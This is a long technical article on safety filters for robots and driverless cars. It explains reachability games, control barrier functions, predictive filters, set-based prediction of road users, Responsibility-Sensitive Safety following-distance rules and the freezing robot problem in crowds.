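# Safety filters that depend on predicting the behavior of other agents

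## How a safety filter works and where other agents enter it

A safety filter monitors the actions a robot or vehicle is about to take and changes those that could lead to a failure. Researchers have built such filters for driverless cars, walking robots and drones. The filter sits between the controller that pursues the robot's goal and the motors or brakes, and for most of a normal trip it changes nothing. Filters have become more useful as more controllers are learned from data. A neural network can drive well for months without any proof that it will never steer into a wall. Engineers can still use the network by adding a separate filter that they can analyze on its own.

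Collisions with people, cars and other robots differ from other failures because these agents move of their own accord. Whether a car can safely drive on may depend on what a pedestrian does in the next second, which no sensor can measure. The designer has to supply an assumption or a forecast about that behavior, and the filter can be no more reliable than that assumption or forecast.

### The parts of a filter

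The vocabulary comes largely from *The Safety Filter*, a review by Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023). The ego agent is the robot or vehicle that carries the filter. Its task policy is the controller it uses to reach its goal, such as arriving at an address on time. The failure set contains the situations that must never occur, such as any in which the vehicle touches a person.

An ego agent can be outside the failure set now and still be unable to avoid entering it later. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Derajić, 2026) gives the example of a car that is still several meters from a wall but approaching it so fast that no braking or steering can prevent the crash. Roboticists call such situations inevitable collision states. The safe set excludes them and contains only the situations from which the ego agent can still avoid failure, now and at every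 later time. Nobody can check infinitely many future moments one by one, so engineers look for a set in which every situation offers at least one action that keeps the ego agent inside the set, which means it can stay there indefinitely by always choosing such an action.

It is easy to find some safe set but hard to find a large one. In a world where nothing else moves, a robot standing in a free spot is safe for as long as it stays there, but Hsu and colleagues note that customers may not want a robot that does nothing. The size of the safe set largely determines how often the filter intervenes. A filter is conservative to the extent that it blocks actions that would have been safe, and permissive to the extent that it allows them.

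At run time the filter has a monitor, a fallback policy and a rule for intervention. The fallback policy is a controller designed only to avoid failure; in a car it may be as simple as full braking. The monitor works out where the task policy's proposed action would put the car one control cycle later, say after a tenth of a second. If the fallback policy could still keep the car safe from there, the action passes. If not, the filter intervenes and changes the action. The fallback policy still works at that point because the previous cycle's check established that it would. The same reasoning applies in every cycle, so a car that starts in the safe set stays in it whatever the task policy proposes. The filter only has to keep the fallback policy available and may never hand it control.

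### Three designs

Suppose a car drives at 10 m/s toward a wall and can brake at 5 m/s². It needs 2 seconds and 10²/(2 × 5) = 10 m to stop. Three common safety filter designs treat this car differently.

One uses a value function. It assigns to each state x (the positions and speeds of everything that matters) a number V(x), which is the smallest margin to failure that the car will ever have from then on if it does its best. A negative value means that the crash is inevitable. For the car and the wall, V is simply the distance to the wall minus the stopping distance. The filter is then a switch:

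> apply the task policy's action if V(next state) ≥ 0; otherwise apply the fallback policy

V is zero at 10 m from the wall. Another tenth of a second at full speed would bring it to −1 m, so the filter switches to full braking. It doesn't intervene before then, and no correct filter could be more permissive. But if the task policy keeps driving toward the wall, control can switch rapidly back and forth at the edge of the safe set, which makes the driving rough. V also takes a lot of computation to find. The standard method, Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, works backward from the failure set over a grid of all possible states. Hsu and colleagues put its practical limit at about six state variables, and a second car adds its own position, heading and speed to the count.

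A control barrier function replaces the switch with the smallest sufficient correction. The designer finds a function h(x) that is positive inside some safe set, usually smaller than the largest possible one, and the filter limits how fast h may fall:

> minimize ‖u − u_task‖² subject to dh/dt ≥ −α·h

Here u_task is the action that the task policy proposes, u is the action that the filter lets through, and α is a constant that the designer tunes. The filter allows almost any action far from danger, where h is large, but no action that lowers h at the edge of the safe set. If h is again the distance minus the stopping distance, and α is 1 per second, the car may hold 10 m/s until it is 20 m from the wall. If it were still moving at that speed 15 m from the wall, it would have to brake at 2.5 m/s² or harder, and at 10 m it would have to brake at the full 5 m/s². The braking starts earlier than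 with the switch and builds up gradually. For many vehicles, a computer can solve this small problem in every cycle. Finding h is the hard part, and there is no general method for it.

A poorly chosen h can mark unsafe states as safe (a false-safe error), which leads to crashes, or mark safe states as unsafe (a false-unsafe error), which restricts what the system can do. In *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026) tested value functions and barrier functions in the same filter, using 100 runs of a simulated race car for each function. With one barrier function derived by hand, which had a false-safe rate of 25.5%, the car finished only 68 of its 100 runs without a collision. A barrier function learned by a neural network had no false-safe errors and a false-unsafe rate of 36.8%. With it the car never crashed, and it got farther around the track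 than with the exact largest safe set. Conservatism had no downside in this test, but the car was the only moving object on the track.

The predictive filter needs no function worked out beforehand. It searches on the spot for an escape plan that begins as close as possible to what the task policy wants to do. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, introduced a version for controllers that learn by trial and error. In its basic form the search is:

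> minimize ‖u₀ − u_task‖² subject to x_k ∉ F at every step k of the plan, and x_H ∈ Ω

Here u₀ is the plan's first action, the x_k are the states the plan should lead to, H is the number of steps, F is the failure set, and Ω is a small set of states that engineers already know to be safe, such as standing still. The filter applies the first action and then plans again. If it finds no new plan, it follows the rest of the last good one. For the car at 10 m/s, a plan that ends in standstill takes at least 2 seconds, so a filter that planned only 1 second ahead would find none.

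A filter can prevent every collision and still leave the task unfinished, even when all the obstacles are fixed. *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies* (Jun and Joa, 2026) reports simulated parking runs with a predictive filter that followed only the task policy's top-ranked maneuver. In the 50 layouts where a wall blocked that maneuver, the car never reached a parking spot. In the illustrated run, it stopped near the wall and stayed there. With the paper's own filter, which considered all four candidate maneuvers at once, the car reached a spot in 99 of 100 runs and never collided.

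### Where another agent enters

All three designs depend on a prediction of the next state. Control theorists write it as

> x_next = f(x, u, d)

where u is the ego agent's action and d, the "disturbance", stands for everything that the ego agent does not control. In an empty hall d is a gust of wind or a worn motor. In a street it also includes the next step of every pedestrian and the next move of every driver. No filter can evaluate f until someone has specified d, and there are three ways to do so.

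The designer can set a control bound, which is a set D of actions the other agent might take, such as walking in any direction at up to 2 m/s. The filter then passes an action only if it is safe for every d in D. If the filter uses a value function, the designer computes it as a game in which the other agent always picks the worst action in D.

A forecast is narrower and gives either the other agent's likely path or a prediction set, which is a region that should contain the agent's future position with a stated probability. The filter treats that region as an obstacle whose motion is fixed in advance, whatever the ego agent does.

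A response model replaces the fixed timetable by making d depend on u, so the pedestrian does one thing if the car slows and another if it does not. This is more realistic, because people do react this way. *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (2026) starts from the observation that the robot's actions may strongly influence human behavior. But an error in the model now affects the filter's estimate of what its own intervention will achieve.

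### A car and a pedestrian

The same car could face a pedestrian instead of a wall. The car is 5 m long, drives at 10 m/s, and is 10 m from a point where the pedestrian might cross. The pedestrian stands 1 m to the side of the car's path and can move at 2 m/s, so they could be in the way after half a second. The car can stop short of the crossing point only if it brakes now. If it drives on, its front reaches the point after 1 second and its rear clears it after 1.5 seconds.

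| Assumption about the pedestrian | May the car drive on? |
|---|---|
| Stands still | Yes |
| May cross at up to 2 m/s | No. The pedestrian could be in the path from 0.5 s onward, and the car occupies the crossing point from 1.0 to 1.5 s |
| May cross, but at no more than 0.6 m/s | Yes. In 1.5 s the pedestrian covers 0.9 m and is still beside the path |
| Will stay beside the path for 1.5 s with 95% probability | Yes, if the designer accepts a 5% chance of error |
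| Waits as long as the car keeps its speed | Yes |

The positions, speeds and brakes are the same in every row, so the right action depends only on the assumption. With a control bound, the right action changes at a bound of 1 m in 1.5 seconds, or about 0.67 m/s, which is a slow walking pace.

Both kinds of mistake cause problems. Suppose the filter lets the car drive on because the pedestrian is standing still, and half a second later the pedestrian sets off at 2 m/s. The car is then 5 m from the crossing point, and even with full braking it arrives there at about 7 m/s, just after the pedestrian has stepped into its path. A filter that uses the 2 m/s bound avoids this, but it also brakes to a halt for people who are waiting for a bus.

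In her course *Decision-Making & Control for Safe Interactive Autonomy* (2024), Leung similarly asks students whether an autonomous car should brake for a human driver, and answers that it depends. Driving rules that companies and researchers have proposed show the same dependence. *Towards Data-Driven Synthesis of Autonomous Vehicle Safety Concepts* (Leung, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) expresses six of these rules in one mathematical framework. The six differ partly in what they assume the other driver will do, from holding speed and steering constant to trying to cause a crash.

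### Why a static obstacle is easier

If a pillar stood where the pedestrian stands, 1 m from the car's path, it would still be 1 m from the path in 1.5 seconds, so the car could drive past at full speed. If the pillar stood in the path, the filter would only have to compare the distance to it with the car's stopping distance. In both cases the designer needs to know only how well the car brakes and where the pillar is, and can measure both.

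Stopping is also enough to keep a robot safe when nothing around it moves. Hsu and colleagues prove this for a robot in a building that it has never mapped. The filter rejects any action that would leave the robot unable to stop within the space its sensors have already found to be free. In a static building, free space stays free and the known part of it only grows, so a safe stopping plan remains safe. This argument fails around people, because someone may walk into the space the robot needs to stop, and a stopped robot may still be in someone's way.

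Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, work out how much distance the difference costs. A robot with speed v and braking power b must keep more than v²/2b from a fixed obstacle. If the obstacle can move at up to V, the robot must add V·v/b, which is the distance the obstacle can cover while the robot brakes. For the car and the pedestrian the extra term is 4 m, so braking would have to begin at 14 m instead of 10. (The formula allows for a pedestrian who walks up the road toward the car, and both distances leave out reaction time.)

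### Guarantee and assumption

Mitsch and colleagues checked their results with a theorem prover, a program that verifies each step of a mathematical proof, and they list every guarantee next to the assumption it needs. If obstacles never move, the robot never hits one. If obstacles move but have a known top speed, the robot never hits one while the robot is moving, although one may still run into it after it has stopped. Guaranteeing that the robot also leaves others enough room to stop requires two more assumptions, a minimum for their braking power and a maximum for their reaction time.

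Under a guarantee of this kind, the ego agent will stay out of the failure set if the other agents behave as assumed. Hsu and colleagues complain that critics mistake such results for promises of absolute safety, when they only give the conditions under which a system avoids a given class of failures. That is a fair defense of the mathematics, but showing that the conditions hold is the harder part of the work. A computer can check the proof, but whether pedestrians stay below 2 m/s is an empirical question. A jogger can exceed that speed, and the car may then hit the jogger even though the theorem is true.

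Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021) point out in *Predictive control barrier functions* that even minor deviations from the model can make a predictive filter fail, and they add a recovery procedure that steers the system back toward states where the filter works. A probabilistic guarantee is weaker in another way, because it ensures safety only with probability 1 − δ, so failures can occur at a rate of up to δ even when every assumption holds. Hsu and colleagues find that acceptable for a robot vacuum cleaner but much less so for a car, where rare events are often the ones that matter.

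A safety filter has to make some assumptions about other agents. The survey *Methods for Collision-Free Navigation of Multiple Mobile Robots in Unknown Cluttered Environments* (2014) notes that without assumptions about moving obstacles, nobody can guarantee that a safe path exists. Leung, Bajcsy and colleagues observed in 2021 that carmakers, researchers and regulators had reached no general agreement on which assumptions to adopt.

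## Bounding what other agents could do

A filter that uses a control bound needs only a limit on what another agent could do, not an estimate of what it will probably do. The widest defensible bound comes from physical limits, such as the grip of a car's tires. Traffic rules give narrower bounds, which leave the ego agent more room but hold only if people obey the rules.

### A game against the other agent

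With another agent present, Hamilton–Jacobi reachability becomes a game in which the ego agent tries to stay out of the failure set and the other agent tries to force it in. Few people want a collision, but assuming a hostile driver also covers careless ones, because a hostile driver could choose any action that a careless driver takes by accident.

The value function V of this game satisfies the Isaacs equation, which carries the name of the mathematician Rufus Isaacs. With time divided into short steps, it reads:

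> V(x) = min{ g(x), max over u of min over d of V(f(x, u, d)) }

The state x contains the positions and speeds of both agents. The margin g(x) measures how far they are from failure in that state. For two cars, it could be the distance between them, which is negative once they overlap. As before, f(x, u, d) is the next state if the ego agent does u and the other agent does d.

For each ego action u, the inner minimum finds the other agent's action d, within the control bound D, that leads to the worst next state. The maximum then selects the ego action whose worst case is least bad. The outer minimum takes the smaller of that result and the present margin, so a state that is already a collision keeps a negative value even if the cars could separate afterward. Because the minimum over d is inside the maximum over u, the other agent chooses its action knowing the ego agent's, which gives it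 a small advantage and makes the result slightly cautious.

V appears on both sides, so a computer solves the equation iteratively. It starts with V = g at every grid point, computes the right-hand side, replaces V with the result, and repeats. After ten rounds, V is the worst margin over the next ten steps. The region of negative values spreads outward from the failure set with each round until the values stop changing.

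If V(x) is zero or more, so is g(x), and the ego agent has at least one action that keeps V at zero or more in the next state, whatever the other agent does within D. The same is true in every later state, so the ego agent can avoid failure forever, and this guarantee is not probabilistic. If V(x) is negative, the other agent can force a failure, so no filter could safely admit the state under the same bound. The method therefore finds the largest possible safe set for a given D.

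The Isaacs equation also accounts for the ego agent's later reactions. *On Infusing Reachability-Based Safety Assurance within Planning Frameworks for Human-Robot Vehicle Interactions* (Leung, Schmerling and colleagues, 2019) contrasts this approach with forward reachability, in which engineers compute every place the other car could reach within some time and the ego agent plans a path around that whole region. The region grows quickly, and the plan doesn't account for the ego agent's ability to see where the other car goes and respond. The Isaacs equation includes another maximum over ego actions at every future step, so the same bound on the other car's behavior forbids fewer states.

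In the previous section's example, a pedestrian stands 1 m beside the car's path and may cross at up to 2 m/s. If the car drives on, the worst case is that the pedestrian sets off at once, so the inner minimum is negative. Speeding up does not help, because the car would have to cover 15 m in the half second the pedestrian needs to reach its path. Full braking stops the car exactly at the crossing point, so the worst-case margin is zero. Braking therefore gives the maximum, and V is zero.

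The pedestrian's current speed does not affect this result, because the bound allows them to reach 2 m/s immediately. At this distance the car would brake for anyone within 3 m of its path, which is how far a person can walk in the 1.5 seconds the car needs to clear the crossing point. On a busy street, these zones can cover all the free space and stop the car, which is known as the freezing robot problem.

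### The cost of the grid

Leung and colleagues solved the continuous-time version of the equation for two cars. They needed seven state variables: the other car's relative position along and across the road, its relative heading and its speed, plus the ego car's forward speed, sideways speed and rate of turning. The grid had about 10 million points, with 13 values for each position variable and 9 for each of the others. The computation took about 70 hours on an eight-core processor. The grid was still coarse, with neighboring points 2.5 m apart along the road and more than 0.8 m apart across it.

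An eighth variable with nine values would multiply the work by at least nine, to about 26 days. A second human-driven car would add four variables, and at the same resolution and time per point, that computation would take more than a century. This is why grid methods are used only with a handful of variables.

Almost all of the computation happens before the trip. On the road, the car only has to look up V and its slope in a stored table, which takes almost no time. Engineers can also compute a separate table for each obstacle and make the car satisfy the constraints from all of them at once, as Leung and colleagues did for the human-driven car and a wall. However, a maneuver that avoids one obstacle may steer the car into another, so the guarantee for each pair of car and obstacle does not extend to the whole scene.

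Researchers are still working on scenes with more cars. In *Multi-agent interaction and enhanced safety in autonomous overtaking with backward reachability analysis*, Paparazzo, Doria Fragomeni and colleagues (2026) reduce the computation by fitting the grid to realistic driving situations. In their simulations, a car overtakes on a two-lane road with traffic ahead and in the oncoming lane. A safety constraint takes effect only near states from which a collision could become unavoidable, and a separate module uses the reachability results to continuously assess the danger from several human drivers.

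### Swapping lanes with a careless driver

Leung and colleagues tested their filter on traffic weaving, in which two cars start side by side and must swap lanes within a limited time and distance, as cars do where a highway entrance and exit share a stretch of road. The ego agent was X1, a full-size research car at Stanford University. For safety, the other car was either virtual or a one-tenth-scale model. In most trials, a person steered the virtual car with a joystick, and X1 received its exact position. In the others, X1 used laser scanners to track the model, which was remote-controlled. The team reduced the highway speed of about 28 m/s to about 8 m/s, and to 4 m/s for the small car.

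X1's task policy was a planner that forecast the human's behavior and chose a new trajectory about three times per second. A controller running at 100 Hz followed the trajectory and contained the filter. When V was above 0.05 m, the filter did not restrict the controller. Otherwise, the controller could use only steering, throttle and brake commands that would keep V from falling further, whatever the other driver did, and it chose the ones that best fit the planned trajectory.

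The team compared this design with two others, one that used the same controller without a filter and one that added a switch ordering the strongest possible escape maneuver. When the human drivers swerved carelessly toward X1, the unfiltered controller did not react, the switch made X1 brake hard and swerve far out of its lane, and the constraint-based filter made it swerve more gently. The filter was almost as safe as the switch, measured by how far and how long V was negative, and almost as comfortable as the unfiltered controller, measured by the forces on the car. X1 avoided collisions even when the other driver acted dangerously.

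But V fell below zero with every controller, including the two that should have prevented it. In one run, V dropped from about 0.5 m to −0.3 m within a few tenths of a second. At that value, a perfectly hostile driver could have made the cars overlap by 30 cm. The human drivers were careless but not perfectly hostile, so the violation did not end in a crash.

Leung and colleagues trace the error mainly to the model of their own car. The computation assumed that X1 could change its steering angle instantly, but the real steering takes about 2 seconds to go from one extreme to the other. A larger threshold would not have solved the problem, because V is only about 0.5 m when the cars are side by side. A threshold high enough to give the steering time would have blocked the lane swap even with a considerate driver. A more accurate model would need one or two more state variables, which the grid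 could hardly fit.

The bound on the human driver, by contrast, was too loose. To save a variable, the team assumed the other car could change its curvature instantly, which no real car can do. As a result, X1 could swerve away from a car that stayed in its own lane but drove slightly off-center. The team also had to give both cars the same limits on power, steering and grip. Otherwise the faster car could chase the slower one indefinitely, and the guarantee would hold only for a limited time.

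In one simulation, the team compared the bound with a forecast that the human would keep their present heading and speed, and had the human's car curve into X1's lane. X1 entered an inevitable collision state and crashed when it used the forecast, but avoided both the other car and a wall at the edge of the road when it used the bound. The simulated driver did what the forecast ruled out, so the comparison does not measure how often such a forecast fails in traffic.

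### Every lawful motion

Purely physical bounds can make ordinary driving impossible. *Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants and its Applications to Safe Motion Planning* (Koschi, 2021) gives the example of two cars approaching each other on a two-lane road. Either could physically swerve across the center line at any moment, so neither could ever pass the other safely. Planning only for the most likely behavior avoids this problem but leaves the car unprotected when someone does something unlikely. Koschi's set-based prediction takes a middle course by computing all the motions of each road user that are both physically possible and allowed by traffic rules.

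The method is a form of forward reachability. It combines several simple models, each of which covers more motions than the road user could perform. One model limits only acceleration. If a vehicle can accelerate by at most a in any direction, after t seconds it is within ½at² of the point it would have reached at constant velocity. With Koschi's default of 8 m/s² for motor vehicles, this radius is 4 m after 1 second and 36 m after 3 seconds. Another model keeps the vehicle in lanes that run in its direction and caps its speed at 1.2 times the speed limit. Other models rule out reversing, violating right of way and merging too closely in front of the ego vehicle.

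Each model's region contains every lawful motion, so the software can intersect the regions without excluding any of those motions. For an oncoming car, the overlap is a strip of its own lane, which leaves the ego vehicle room to pass. Wherever a road user the sensors cannot detect could emerge from behind a parked truck or a building and get in the ego vehicle's way, the software adds an imaginary vehicle, cyclist or pedestrian and predicts its lawful motions in the same way.

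A predictive filter then treats the predicted sets as moving obstacles. In a parking lot in 2018, a BMW followed a fixed path at 2 m/s under a task policy that ignored pedestrians. The filter added a braking phase to every proposed trajectory and approved it only if the car would stop without touching any predicted set. When a pedestrian blocked the path, no new trajectory passed the check, so the car completed the last approved one and stopped in front of them. It drove on after they walked away.

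Because the software predicts each road user separately, the sets can include combinations of motions that cannot happen together. The predicted set for a fast car behind a slow truck may extend well beyond the truck, as if the car could drive through it. Koschi and Althoff remove this part in *Interaction-Aware Occupancy Prediction of Road Vehicles*. If there is only one lane in that direction, the car's front can get no farther than the foremost point the truck could reach, minus the truck's length.

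The benefit depends on the situation. In one simulation, the ego vehicle had to pass an obstacle on a rural road while a truck and a faster car approached from the other side. When the oncoming vehicles could accelerate at up to 8 m/s², the cut removed little more than one truck length. On a snowy road, with a limit of 2.5 m/s², the uncut sets blocked the way past the obstacle, and the cut opened a safe path. On roads with several lanes in each direction, the cut made no difference because the following car could change lanes.

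The prediction adapts when somebody breaks a rule. If the sensors see a pedestrian moving at 3 m/s, the software replaces the default limit of 2 m/s with 3.5 m/s for that person. If a car enters a lane for oncoming traffic, the software stops assuming that it will keep out of such lanes. This protects the ego vehicle against a violation that continues, but the adjustment comes only after the violation has begun. (Other filters move in the opposite direction and narrow the bounds as they infer what a particular person intends.)

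Koschi tested the prediction in 2019 on four drives along a 17 km route on urban and rural roads in and near Munich. The software had to raise the 2 m/s limit on speed for 5.8% of the 15,650 pedestrians it detected, and the 1 m/s² limit on acceleration for 6.9%. Only 0.2% of motor vehicles exceeded the speeding allowance. Koschi attributes most of the violations to measurement errors and incomplete maps, so these figures do not show how often people break rules. Whether a violation is real matters less for the filter, since it has to rely on the measured speed either way.

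A human drove while the prediction ran live in the car, taking about 10 milliseconds per cycle. The researchers computed the ego vehicle's trajectories afterward from the recordings, because they did not yet have permission to let the system drive on public roads. They found a new collision-free trajectory in all but a few situations. This suggests that lawful bounds usually leave room to drive, although the recordings could not show how other drivers would have responded to those trajectories.

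### A rule for following distance

Mobileye, which makes driver assistance systems, proposed a simpler set of rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which needs neither a grid nor a predicted region for each road user. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) present RSS as an alternative to proving safety by test mileage. They estimate that a company would have to drive 30 billion miles to show that its cars cause at most one fatality per billion hours, and would have to start again after every change to the planning software.

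RSS turns a legal idea, the duty to take reasonable care, into formulas. It builds on five rules: do not hit someone from behind, do not cut in recklessly, treat right of way as something that others give, be careful where visibility is limited, and avoid any accident you can avoid without causing another. The first of these leads to a minimum gap between two cars in the same lane:

> d_min = max{ 0, v_r·ρ + ½·a_acc·ρ² + (v_r + ρ·a_acc)² / (2·b_own) − v_f² / (2·b_front) }

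The rear car drives at v_r and the front car at v_f. The response time ρ is the delay before the rear car starts to brake, and a_acc is the highest acceleration it might have during that delay. The rear car then brakes at a rate of at least b_own, while the front car brakes at a rate of at most b_front. The first two terms give the distance the rear car travels before it reacts, the third gives its braking distance, and the last subtracts the distance the front car travels before it stops.

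Suppose both cars drive at 20 m/s. The rear car has a response time of 0.5 seconds, might accelerate at 2 m/s² during it, and can brake at 4 m/s². It travels 10 + 0.25 m before braking and another 21²/8 = 55.1 m while braking, or 65.4 m in all. The required gap then depends only on the assumption about the driver in front:

| Hardest braking assumed for the car ahead | Distance it needs to stop | Required gap |
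|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s² | 50.0 m | 15.4 m |
| 8 m/s² | 25.0 m | 40.4 m |
| 9.8 m/s² (1 g) | 20.4 m | 45.0 m |
| No limit | 0 m | 65.4 m |

If the rear car keeps a gap of 15.4 m and the car ahead brakes at 8 m/s² after all, they collide about 2.2 seconds later, with the rear car still about 12 m/s faster. If it keeps 40.4 m and no car ahead ever brakes that hard, the extra 25 m was unnecessary. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that a very high value of b_front makes the assumption safer but the driving extremely defensive. They note that with no limit, the car would have to treat every moving car ahead as if it were standing still. They argue that regulators should set the values.

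The rule works as a safety filter, with a monitor that compares the actual gap with d_min. Once the gap becomes too short, the car may accelerate at no more than a_acc during the response time and must then brake at b_own or harder until the gap is safe again. The proof that the car never hits the one ahead uses the same step-by-step argument as for other filters. A dangerous period always begins at a safe distance, and braking then ends it without a collision. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (Hasuo, 2022) describes the approach as more a way to break safety down into conditions that others can check than a technique for driving safely. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) reports such a check for motion along the lane, using the theorem prover KeYmaera X.

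RSS also takes little computation, even in traffic with many cars. The car calculates a separate limit on its acceleration for each neighbor and follows the strictest one. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues chose their definitions so that these limits never conflict. If RSS also required a car to speed up when another approached fast from behind, the car could have to accelerate and brake at the same time.

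Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, point out that the original formula compares only where the two cars stop, so it can miss a collision before then. Suppose the rear car in the example could brake at 8 m/s² and the front car at only 4 m/s². The rear car would stop well short of the front car's final position, so the formula gives a required gap of zero. But the rear car closes in by 1.9 m before its better brakes take effect, so it would hit the front car before stopping. The original proof assumed that the rear car had the weaker brakes. Koopman and colleagues add a second calculation for cases where it does not.

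For pedestrians, RSS assumes much less than the worst case. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider a person standing on a residential street who might accelerate at 2 m/s² for half a second and then slow to a stop at the same rate. That person would move 50 cm, so the car must stay outside a circle of that radius around them. Under this rule, the car in the earlier example could pass the pedestrian standing 1 m from its path without slowing down, although the game with a bound of 2 m/s required it to brake. The results differ because RSS assumes the pedestrian will notice the car and stop.

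### When people break the rules

Assuming that people follow traffic rules narrows the bounds, but those bounds can fail when drivers speed, run red lights or brake harder than expected. A car can follow every RSS rule and still kill someone. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe a pedestrian waiting on the sidewalk at a red light. The car has a green light and may approach at normal speed. If the pedestrian steps out when the car can no longer stop, the car hits them and, under RSS, is not responsible.

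Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reply that no car can be guaranteed to avoid every collision. A car in the middle lane of a highway, with others in front, behind and on both sides, cannot protect itself if one of them steers into it. It could rule out such situations only by staying in the parking lot. They also deny that RSS permits a car to ignore other people's mistakes. Having the right of way does not entitle a car to hit someone who has already entered the road at a safe distance. If another driver fails to respond properly, the car must brake or swerve out of the way if it can do so without endangering anyone else.

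This duty answers part of the objection, because a car that follows RSS must do more than avoid blame, and a driver's first mistake need not lead to a crash. But the protection is weaker than the rest of RSS, because the evasive maneuver relies on a forecast that the other driver will keep their present acceleration, or stop if they are braking. Leung and colleagues' simulated crash arose from a similar forecast, that the other driver would hold their heading and speed. RSS includes a proof that there will be no collisions if everyone responds properly, but no comparable proof for a car among people who do not.

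Bounds can fail even when everyone obeys the law. Koopman and colleagues note that most vehicles are not designed to brake harder than 1 g, but that some on public roads probably can, for example because they have upgraded brakes or tires. The ego vehicle may also brake less hard than its designers assumed because its brakes are hot or wet or its tires are worn. If its braking in the example fell from 4 to 2 m/s² while the car ahead could still brake at 8 m/s², the required gap would grow from 40.4 to 95.5 m. A car that always allowed for the worst road and the worst brakes would be safe, but very few people would want to use it.

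Koopman and colleagues propose dividing driving conditions into many narrow sets, such as flat, dry pavement or an icy hill, each with its own strict bounds. Within each set, the proof holds without probabilities. The uncertainty is then whether the car has recognized which set it is in. This makes the bounds less wasteful, but someone still has to measure how often the car recognizes its conditions correctly.

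Standards have begun to address which assumptions are reasonable. IEEE 2846, published in 2022, lists the kinds of assumptions about other road users that a safety model must consider in common driving situations, such as how hard the car ahead might brake, but it does not set their values. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, requires that the system cause no collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable. As Koopman and colleagues describe SOTIF, a standard on the safety of intended functions, developers sort scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are safe, reduce the known unsafe ones, and keep searching for unsafe ones that nobody has thought of.

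A company that applies RSS under IEEE 2846 must state how hard it expects the car ahead to brake, but it decides whether to assume 4 or 8 m/s². To defend the shorter following gap that 4 m/s² allows, it would need data on how hard people brake on the roads where its cars drive.

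## The freezing robot problem

A planner or filter that treats too much of the space around people as dangerous can leave a robot with no permitted path. Trautman and Krause (2010) called this the freezing robot problem in *Unfreezing the robot*. Once the surroundings become complex enough, the planner rates every path forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes unnecessary evasive maneuvers. Trautman (2013) notes in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* that a usable path typically exists in these situations. The evasive maneuvers can also be dangerous. In one run through a cafeteria, Trautman's robot hit a wall while trying to avoid people.

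Trautman and Krause wrote about planners, which choose a whole path, but a safety filter can freeze a robot in the same way. If the filter rejects everything except the fallback policy, and the fallback policy is to stop, the robot stands still until the people leave.

### Uncertain forecasts or missing cooperation

*Sparse Interacting Gaussian Processes* (2017) reports that before 2010, nearly every system for driving a robot among people first forecast where they would go and then planned around the forecast. Many researchers blamed freezing on the uncertainty of these forecasts. Suppose a robot's estimate of a person's velocity is accurate to within 0.3 m/s in any direction. Its forecast of the person's position is then accurate to within 0.3 m after 1 second but only to within 1.5 m after 5 seconds, so the region where the person might be is 25 times as large. Any change of pace would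 enlarge it further. With several people nearby, the regions merge and leave the robot no clear path.

If uncertainty causes the robot to freeze, better forecasts should prevent it. Some researchers built more accurate models of how individuals walk. Du Toit and Burdick simply kept the uncertainty fixed at the level of the sensor noise, reasoning that the robot replans whenever it gets a new measurement.

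Trautman and Krause offered a different explanation, which is that the planner assumes nobody will make room. To show that this matters more, Trautman asks what would happen if the forecasts were perfect. The planner looks for the robot path r with the lowest expected cost:

> J(r) = sum over all possible futures of p(future) · c(r, future)

A "future" is one complete set of paths for everyone else, p is its probability, and the cost c combines the length of the robot's path r with penalties for collisions. With a perfect forecast, one future has probability 1, and J(r) is the cost of r in that future. Each additional person still leaves less free space in the room, so in a dense enough crowd even the best path includes a long detour or a collision.

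Uncertainty does not help, because the planner then has to avoid places where people might go as well as those where they will go. More exactly:

> min over r of J(r) ≥ average over futures of [ min over r of c(r, future) ]

The left-hand side is the average cost when the planner must choose a path before it knows the future, and the right-hand side is the average cost when it knows the future and picks the best path for each case. Replanning along the way can narrow the gap, but neither replanning nor better forecasting can bring the average cost below the right-hand side, which is already prohibitively high in a dense crowd.

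Suppose three people walk side by side toward a robot in a corridor 2.5 m wide. If each person is 0.5 m wide and they spread out evenly, there are four gaps of 25 cm. A robot 0.5 m wide can't fit through any of them, however well it predicts the three paths. But if the people move to one side, they leave a gap of 1 m. Trautman's recordings of pedestrians include a row of walkers who parted like this for someone coming toward them.

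People waiting at a bus stop, by contrast, leave the road free. With the 2 m/s bound from the previous section, a car would still brake for anyone within 3 m of its path, but a forecast that they will stay where they are lets it drive on. Trautman himself shows a sparse crowd in which reducing the uncertainty is enough to get the robot through. His conclusion that forecasts and their uncertainty have little to do with freezing is therefore too broad. It holds when people occupy the space the robot needs, but not when the forecast only makes free space look occupied.

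### Interacting Gaussian processes

Trautman and Krause's remedy treats the robot as a member of the crowd and forecasts its path together with everyone else's. It starts with a separate forecast for the robot and for each person. Each forecast is a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over whole curves, which gives a high probability to smooth paths that fit the positions observed so far and end near the expected destination. Trautman set the parameters using recorded tracks of people walking.

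Because the forecasts are separate, they can put two people in the same place at the same time. The method corrects this with an interaction term. For every pair of agents and every time step, it multiplies the probability by

> 1 − α·exp(−d² / 2h²)

where d is the distance between the two agents, h sets how much room they need, and α, between 0.9 and 0.99, sets the strength of the effect. If α is 0.99, the factor is 0.01 when two paths meet, 0.40 at a distance of h and 0.99 at 3h. A single near-collision at any moment therefore makes the whole combination of paths improbable. The joint forecast is

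> p(all paths | observations) ∝ (product of the separate forecasts) × (product of the interaction factors)

The computer searches this distribution for the most probable combination of paths, and the robot takes the first step of its own path in that combination. Then the tracking system supplies new positions and the search starts again. An exact search would take too long, so the computer draws random combinations from the separate forecasts and weights each one by its interaction term.

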